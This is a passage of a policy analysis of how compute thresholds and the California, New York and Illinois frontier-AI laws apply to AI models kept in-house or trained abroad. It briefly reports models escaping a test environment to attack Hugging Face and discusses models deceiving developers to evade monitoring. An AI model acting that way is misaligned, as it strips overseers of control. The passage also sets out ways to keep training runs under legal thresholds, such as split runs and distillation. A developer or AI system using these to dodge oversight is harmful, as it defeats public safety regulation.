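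| China's Interim Measures | Providing a generative AI service to the public | None in Article 2 | Public in mainland China | Excluded |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Reaching the compute threshold, for a company that develops and provides AI | 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology and significant risk | Activity in Korea, or effects on its market or users | Probably not covered if the company provides no AI; unclear if it provides other AI |
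| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developing or owning the system, including starting a training run; release for the deployment ban | More than 10^26 operations | Use in interstate or foreign commerce | Developer must take part in testing and hand over materials on request; no ban on internal use |

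## Would duties triggered by training compute close the gap?

Duties triggered by training compute would fix the most obvious fault in release-based laws, because a company would have obligations from the time it planned or started a large run, whether or not it later released the model. But a compute threshold cannot extend a state's law to a run abroad. The threshold that American and Korean lawmakers have mostly chosen, 10^26 FLOP, is also more than it takes to train many leading models.

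### Estimating a run before it starts

Because a developer reserves its chips before a run, it can estimate the compute in advance from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or from each other.

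Suppose a company reserves 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and expects 40% utilisation. The chips would perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and 10^26 after about 29 days. By day 90 it would reach about 3.1 × 10^26. The rule of thumb based on weights and tokens gives a second estimate. Training a model with 2 trillion weights on 26 trillion tokens takes 6 × 2 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^13 operations, which is also about 3.1 × 10^26. A regulator with both estimates would have reason to ask questions if they were far apart.

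Lawmakers can start the duty when the company settles on its training plan, when the run begins, or when the compute used so far passes the threshold. Even the last of these comes long before a release. If the company kept this model in-house for six months after training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a release-based duty would begin about eight months after the run passed 10^26, and if the company never released the model, that duty would never begin.

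Engineers abandon runs that go badly and extend those that go well, so a company would have to update its estimate. A law could require the developer to notify the regulator and secure its network before the run, but most tests would have to wait until the model was at least partly trained.

### American rules that did not wait for a release

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own criteria, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Whether or not they ever sold the model, the companies had to report their planned and current training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results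 of safety tests.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster in one data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The 100,000 chips in the example together have exactly that theoretical peak.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, covering activity planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order shows that a government can write a reporting duty with no reference to release, but it did not last long enough to show how well such a duty works.

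The AI Diffusion Rule, another American rule published in the same month, would have required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have applied to a company that trained a model in California and sent the weights to its own servers in Riyadh. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. In November 2026 the department formally withdrew most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

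### Why the compute figure does not settle whose law applies

A statute that covers "every model above 10^25 FLOP" still needs a link between the developer and the state that passed it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal based that link on nationality and location. It covered American citizens and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. An American company that trained a model through a branch in Riyadh would have had to report the run. If it had set up a separate Saudi company to do the training, that company would not itself have had to report. A Saudi start-up with no American ties would have been outside the rule, no matter how large a model it trained.

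The host state has a simpler link, because the chips are on its soil. Saudi Arabia could require notice of every run above 10^25 FLOP in the Kingdom, although it might give up that power over a hub in an agreement with the guest country. The developer's home state could regulate its companies wherever they train, but a company that expects this can incorporate elsewhere before it starts.

A developer that knows the threshold can also plan a run to stay just below it, as the Gulf company's run stays just below 10^26 operations.

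### Anthropic's disclosure about its own models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably fewer operations than that. Outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

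According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the low figures include the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. If so, leaving out those stages can't be why the figures are low.

This is awkward for South Korea's safety duty, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and California's SB 53, which all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A duty that applies only to models above that threshold would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though their developer is one of the leading companies. A rival with equally good methods could train a comparable model in-house without having to report it.

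However, "most" leaves room for exceptions, and these may be the models that matter most. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. He guesses that Fable 5 used around 3 × 10^26, and he thinks a developer would need about 10^26 to match it even with the improved methods of 2026. These are an outsider's estimates, and he had to revise his earlier ones after the disclosure. If they are roughly right, the threshold still covers the top models, but with almost no margin. Kaplan's statement is also about released models and gives no figures for the ones Anthropic hasn't released.

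Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. However, the models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so it is unclear what he based his claim about the incident on.

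### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. It is hard to measure over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on a given test and researchers move on to harder ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) link many tests statistically to put models on one scale even if they never took the same test. They do not assume that ability grows in any particular way with time or compute. They estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

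At that rate, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C / 6^t after t years. One that now requires 10^26 FLOP would require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. To keep catching models with that ability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every 15 months. Earlier work by Ho on language models implied a rate closer to threefold a year, which would lengthen the interval between cuts to about 25 months. Few legislatures revise a technical law that often, so the power to change the threshold would probably have to go to a regulator.

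The average rate may not apply to every developer. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A start-up working with small runs may therefore gain less than the headline rate suggests. But runs near a legal threshold are large, so this should do little to reassure a regulator. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

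### Distillation, later use and split runs

A developer can also get a more capable model from the same amount of the compute that a law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four ways to do this: fine-tuning, using an existing model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model runs.

Distillation is the best-known kind of reuse. A large "teacher" model produces text, often with worked answers, and the developer trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. Suppose the teacher is the Gulf company's model, with a trillion weights, and the student has 100 billion weights and trains on 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's text. Producing that text takes about 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per weight for each token. Training the student, at six operations per weight for each token, takes another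 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 5.2 × 10^24 is about half the lower threshold of 10^25, although the student acquires part of what the teacher learned in a run 17 times as large.

If the same company trained both models, a training duty at 10^25 would already have applied to the teacher, and the regulator would at least know where to look. The problem is harder when a company distils a model that someone else has released, because it may never need a large training run of its own. Lawmakers could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but that would make a small email-sorting program count as a frontier model if its maker had trained it on a few thousand answers from one. Testing what the student can do seems more sensible than adding the teacher's compute. A student is also usually weaker than its teacher, at least outside the tasks its developer chose, so distillation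 is more useful for staying near the frontier than for advancing it.

Compute spent on using a model does not count as training compute. Once the run in the worked example ends, the company still has its 100,000 chips. With 2 trillion weights, the model needs about 4 × 10^12 operations per token, so at the same utilisation as in training, the chips could generate 10 million tokens a second. That is enough to run half a million copies at once, each at 20 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, but it would still amount to a very large research staff. Extra compute can also improve a model's results on hard problems by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Two companies with identical models would have identical duties under a training threshold, even if one stored its model and the other set half a million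 copies to work on a successor.

Developers can also split a run across several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model, though the sites have to exchange updates constantly over slower connections. Splitting can keep a run under the threshold if the law counts only training on national soil, but not if it counts all the compute that went into the weights. For example, if a company divides a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP equally between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, each state hosts 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

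Developers can also stay below the threshold by splitting training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model using 8 × 10^25 FLOP and hands the weights to a sister company, which uses the same amount again to continue training. If the law counts only the compute each company used itself, neither has trained a model above the threshold. A statute can prevent this by including the compute previously used to train the weights and by treating a corporate group as one developer. This is harder to prevent when the companies are unrelated and the second does not know how much compute the first used.

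### Compute as a first filter

Advocates of compute thresholds know that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they argue that it is the only measure a company can state before the model exists. A model's abilities can't be measured until there is a model to test, and its risk depends both on those abilities and on other factors, such as who can use the model and how well the company guards it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but considers it useful in regulation because it is relatively easy to measure. The paper advises against basing high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, directly on training compute.

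Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for duties triggered by training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). In their scheme, a company that passes the threshold first notifies the regulator. The regulator can then require closer scrutiny, such as tests of the model's abilities and a risk assessment, and the results help determine which safety measures are appropriate. A company with a large but harmless model would only have to do some paperwork and perhaps some tests.

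Under this scheme, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching too many models, because the later steps can screen out the extras but never begin for a model that was missed. That is a good reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duty light, and Anthropic's figures strengthen it. Notification is also more useful for a model that stays in-house than for a product, since the regulator may have no other way to learn that the model exists.

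### Lower the number, raise it, or add another test?

Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. According to IT之家, since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two thresholds.

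David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, at least for Claude. Limiting the duties to large developers would also spare most of the companies he is worried about. His concern would apply more to a law that imposed heavy duties on every developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP, because the number of such models is growing quickly.

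*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Another group of experts wants the threshold lowered.

Both can be right, because they have different aims. If the aim is to cover every model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and the number of covered models will grow. If the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A model that was at the frontier three years ago is then no longer covered, even though it is no safer than it was. The risks from automated research and loss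 of control probably depend more on the most advanced models, while the risk of theft applies to any model with a dangerous ability.

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Legislatures would not have to keep revising the threshold, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run. If a company had trained that model in secret, the threshold would be too low, a fairly harmless error. The uncertainty would be harder on developers of smaller models, who could not tell in advance whether they were covered unless the regulator published the threshold.

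Limits could also depend on measurements of the model during training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. A better algorithm lowers the loss for the same compute, so a limit on loss would reflect algorithmic progress, which a limit on FLOP cannot do. Like a compute limit, it would apply whether or not the company planned a release.

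Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A legal limit would also require every company to measure loss on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others. Both proposals are voluntary so far. McCandlish wants regulation to consider models' actual abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run.

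For now, a low compute threshold for notification and capability tests for more demanding duties look better than a single compute threshold for all duties. This approach would cover the Gulf company's model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, if a state with such a law had a link to the company.

### Should the data-centre operator have duties too?

Most of these duties belong with the developer, because only the developer knows what the run is for, can test the model, and can decide not to give it to staff. The developer's home state can also hold it responsible for a run in another country. But the regulator depends on what the developer chooses to report, so a developer can hide a model by not reporting it.

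The host state can regulate the data centre's operator, which is hard to hide and cannot move its buildings, without any argument about effects abroad. The operator cannot test a customer's model and often cannot see what the customer is computing, but it knows who rents the chips, how many and for how long, and it can follow their power use. A law could therefore require it to check who its customers are and who owns them, much as banks must, and to report any customer whose rented chips could complete a large training run.

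Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it a year later, when Trump revoked the order.

An operator's report would be less precise than a developer's. The operator can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the rental, but it does not know the utilisation. For the run in the worked example, it would estimate 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. It also might not know whether the customer was training a model or answering millions of users' questions. Power use can give a hint, since it tends to be steadier in training. Large online services would therefore appear in the reports alongside frontier developers.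 A regulator could rule out most of them with a phone call, but cloud customers would still object to having the scale of their work disclosed.

There are two larger problems. Many of the biggest developers run their own data centres, so the same company would file both reports and the second would be no check on the first. A developer that rents can split its training run across several operators, each of which sees only part of it. The state would have to combine their reports, and would need other states' help if the sites were in different countries.

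Algorithmic progress makes the operator's task harder as well. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the company in the example could still reach 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If that is enough for a dangerous model, regulators have to watch many more data centres. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One of these proposals, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them is monitored.

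Even so, the two duties work better together than alone. If an operator reports that a customer has rented 100,000 chips for three months and the customer has reported no training run, the regulator can ask the customer what it used the chips for.

Export licences for advanced chips can also impose conditions without waiting for a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply such chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Data centres must check their customers' ownership. American export controls had not previously barred this kind of remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*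 (2026). The rule covers who uses the chips rather than what a model can do. But licences can carry other conditions, and a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already requires customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. The US government could similarly require reports of large training runs as a condition of a licence for chips bound for Riyadh.

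## Do the US state laws on frontier developers reach models kept in-house?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models kept in-house, because they apply to companies that train very large models, whether or not they release them. The largest companies must manage the risks of using such models internally and report on them to the state. Companies with little revenue have far fewer duties. None of the three states could easily enforce its law against a foreign developer with no presence there.

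### How a company becomes a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that may miss many current models. The total includes computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company planning a 90-day run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer on the first day, about four weeks before the run passed the threshold, even if it had no customers or working model.

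The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run behind any model the developer modifies. If two companies split a run between them, the second therefore has to count both halves.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer that lets METR test an in-house model has not deployed it. A restricted release like Project Glasswing probably is deployment, because the partners used the model to look for faults in their own software. Use by the developer's own staff does not count as deployment, regardless of how many use it.

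An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required safety protocols before training and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 still applies once training begins, but it mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk and lets them set the standards.

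### Which duties wait for a release

| When the duty applies | What the developer must do | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| On deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments |
| As long as the company is a large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
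| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| On discovering a critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
| At all times | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and do not punish safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer |

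Only the transparency report depends on a model being released. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also follow the framework, so any promise it makes there about internal use is legally binding.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition includes risks from "storage", so it covers a model that the company trains and never runs again. Unlike the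 EU's Code of Practice, it does not count faster AI research by itself. A company whose in-house model designed its successor would have to consider that work only to the extent that it could lead to such an incident.

### The $500 million test

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory that sells nothing can therefore still count as large. If the company in the Gulf belonged to an oil group, the group's revenue would count toward the $500 million.

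Investment is not revenue, so an independent start-up does not become a large frontier developer by raising money. Safe Superintelligence would probably be exempt from the framework and internal-use summary requirements because it does not plan to sell anything before it has built a superintelligence. It would still have to report incidents if it trained a frontier model. But SB 53's penalty section names only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General apparently could not use it to fine a smaller company, even for concealing an incident.

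The maximum penalty for large developers is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

The Gulf company in the opening case is outside SB 53 on both compute and revenue. As under South Korea's law, further fine-tuning could take its model past the compute threshold, but without revenue the company would still not be a large developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it cannot make the changes itself.

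### What is extensive internal use?

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". SB 53 does not define that phrase, and the New York and Illinois laws repeat it word for word.

"Extensive use" might mean use by many people, in which case 3,000 employees asking a model for help with emails would count, but ten researchers running half a million copies of it would not. If it means the amount of work the model does, the reverse would be true. Both definitions would miss a single agent with permission to change the next model's training code, which could be the most dangerous of the three arrangements. A sensible definition would probably include permissions as well as volume.

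In practice, each company can define "extensive use" in its own framework. The Attorney General could then hold the company to that definition, but a company that uses the term without defining it has promised very little. The review is also tied to a decision to use the model extensively, and an in-house model can spread from team to team without anyone making that decision.

The phrase matters less than one might expect, because the duties to manage risks from internal use, protect unreleased weights and send summaries to the state apply to any internal use, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping a model within one small team.

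SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not set how often it must make one. If a developer's framework provides for one assessment a year, the developer may have nothing new to report in the other three quarters. It can also propose a different reporting schedule, which California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to approve.

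### Why the assessments are confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more of this public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists lawmakers' changes to the bill since the committee first passed it in July. One change removed risk assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure requirements, so that the company would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

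The change was one of several that weakened the bill. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the changes were a response to the bill's opponents, who included several technology trade associations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

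There is a reasonable case for confidentiality. A frank assessment of an in-house model could show a thief what is worth stealing, or describe how the model might evade the company's monitoring. The Legislature included a finding to this effect in the law. A company may also write more candidly for an official than for competitors and the press.

Almost nobody can then check what the company wrote. METR's reviewers needed unpublished examples to see the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and the state receives only a summary. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the summaries, and it gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, test the model or stop its use. The provision on sharing information with other agencies mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries, so it is unclear whether the office could pass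 an alarming summary on to the federal government.

### Which incidents count

In California, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell the state. The European Commission, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself. California's requirement of actual harm was another late change to the bill.

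One kind of reportable incident requires no injury, and it is the most relevant to in-house models. A developer must report when a frontier model uses deception to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

It is unclear whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. No death or injury is publicly known, so the attack would have been reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get out of the test environment and the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for the gap, but lowering it might not have helped. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography would not have been reportable, because a discovery that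 has harmed nobody is not an incident under these laws.

### The first year in California

California has set up the reporting system, and developers can find instructions for submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence on the Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public cannot see how many have arrived, because both are exempt from the state's public records law and the first annual report on incidents, with anonymised figures, is not due until January 2027. That report does not have to cover the summaries, and if it leaves them out, the public will not be able to tell whether a developer submitted four in a year or none.

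Anthropic wrote its frontier compliance framework to meet SB 53, so Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework has no binding provisions on internal use also applies to the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" internal risks, and a general description might satisfy that. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company has an incentive to promise as little as the law allows. The flexibility that Dario Amodei defends also leaves the Attorney General with little to enforce.

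The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a released model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). The framework called for protection against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had put the model in that category. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan, it admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate on its own for long periods. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and no investigation was public at that point.

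The Midas Project made its accusation by comparing the framework with the safety report OpenAI had published with the model. With an in-house model, there would have been no such report. An employee might have noticed the same discrepancy, but SB 53's specific protection for employees who report violations to the Attorney General covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

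The state may also lack the staff for this work. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and could not carry out the bill without new money. The estimate seems to date from a version of the bill in which the department also received the incident reports.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text copies most of SB 53, including the definition of a frontier developer, the revenue test and the duties on internal use (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

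New York will have a somewhat stronger regulator. Developers will send their internal-use summaries to a new office within the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. It can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might eventually ask for more than a summary. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. New York defines an incident the same way California does, so theft without injury still does not count.

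The main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the developer's main owners, its offices in the state and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Because the rule covers developing and operating as well as deploying, a company has to register even if it releases nothing, and its registration could help a regulator find it. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid costs.

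### Illinois and its audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise follows the same pattern as the other two laws. Registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The internal-use summaries have no separate start date, so a developer might have to send them a year before it needs a framework.

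The audit could matter a good deal for in-house models. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section that contains the framework and the summaries, and must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. If a company had promised to monitor every agent with access to its training code but had not done so, the auditor could find out. After the audit, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

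However, the auditor judges whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Part of the act is also still written for released products. A developer must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which sets no clear period for a model it never deploys.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
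| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Stated territorial limit | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None, except for registration |
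| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws together to work as a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their most advanced models in those states and everywhere else. That is a good argument about products, but a weaker one about a model that its developer keeps in one building or in another country.

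### A local company that trains abroad

Suppose a company based in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Riyadh and keeps it in-house. SB 53 applies to any person who has trained such a model and does not specify where the training must take place. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not specifically mention activity in California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the law may apply outside the state.

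SB 53 probably applies even when a company based in California trains its model abroad. The company could object that California's courts presume a state law does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to unpaid overtime for work in other states, even though the employer had its headquarters in California and had largely made its decision about overtime there. But SB 53 mostly regulates what a company does at its headquarters. It requires the company to write a framework, follow it and send summaries to a California agency, and a failure to send them happens in California wherever the chips are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so the law would probably cover any model above the threshold that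 one of them trained in the Gulf.

New York's limit could produce a different result for a New York company, because it depends on the model's location, not the developer's. If engineers in Manhattan wrote the training code, the company developed the model partly in New York. If they use the model through a connection to Riyadh, it is probably "operating" partly in New York, although the act does not define the word. But if all the work took place in Riyadh and the New York head office only paid for it, the act would arguably not apply. Illinois applies a similar limit, but only to registration.

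### A foreign subsidiary

If the San Francisco company instead sets up a Saudi subsidiary to do the training, the subsidiary is the person that trained the model. California would treat the subsidiary as a large frontier developer because its parent's revenue counts toward its size. That does not make the parent a developer, because SB 53 uses affiliates only to measure size.

The parent may still become a frontier developer through its own conduct. If its engineers in California planned the run and started it remotely, the parent "initiated the training" in any ordinary sense. If it received the finished weights and fine-tuned them, it would have to count both the original run and its own work toward the threshold, and would cross it. A parent that used the model without changing it would have a better argument that it had trained nothing.

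In that last arrangement, the subsidiary has made its model available to another company for use, which may count as deployment under SB 53. The law does not define "third party". If a parent is one, sending the weights to San Francisco deploys the model, and the subsidiary must publish a transparency report for a model that has never left the corporate group. A court might well decide that companies under common control are not third parties to each other, but the text does not settle it. In New York or Illinois, a parent that ran the model in the state could face the registration penalty directly, since the penalty applies to any person who "operates" the model there.

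### A foreign company with no presence

Read literally, SB 53 also covers a Saudi company that trains a frontier model in Riyadh and has never dealt with anyone in California, but the state could do very little to enforce the law against it. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026), written before the March amendment, notes that even if New Yorkers can use a Chinese model, the state has no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a developer without a presence in the United States. Registration does not change that, because such a developer can ignore it too. If a foreign developer keeps its model in-house, the state has even less of a connection to it, because the model has no local users.

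The Constitution also prevents a court from hearing a case unless the defendant has a sufficient connection to the state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a German carmaker could not be sued in California over the alleged conduct of its subsidiary in Argentina, even though another subsidiary sold its cars in California. A Saudi developer with no sales in the state would have a stronger defence.

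The Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states and with other countries, also limits state laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes what businesses do elsewhere. But the California law applied to pork sold in California. The Court distinguished it from an older Illinois law on company takeovers, which directly regulated transactions outside Illinois by people with no connection to the state.

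A state is on its safest legal ground in influencing how a product is made elsewhere when that product is sold inside its borders, but an unreleased model is never on sale. To cover such a model, the state has to rely on the developer having its headquarters in the state, or on staff building or using the model there. New York's limit fits these grounds well, which may make the RAISE Act easier to defend in court than SB 53, though a court could also uphold SB 53 by reading a similar limit into it.

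A state law that covers training abroad could also conflict with American foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it interfered with the President's agreements with European governments. A developer might make a similar argument if the US government agreed with Saudi Arabia on how to supervise American companies' training runs there. No such agreement is publicly known, and requiring a developer to send a summary from San Francisco to a state office would intrude much less on foreign policy than the insurance law did.

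## Would federal testing before internal use, or duties based on company size, do better?

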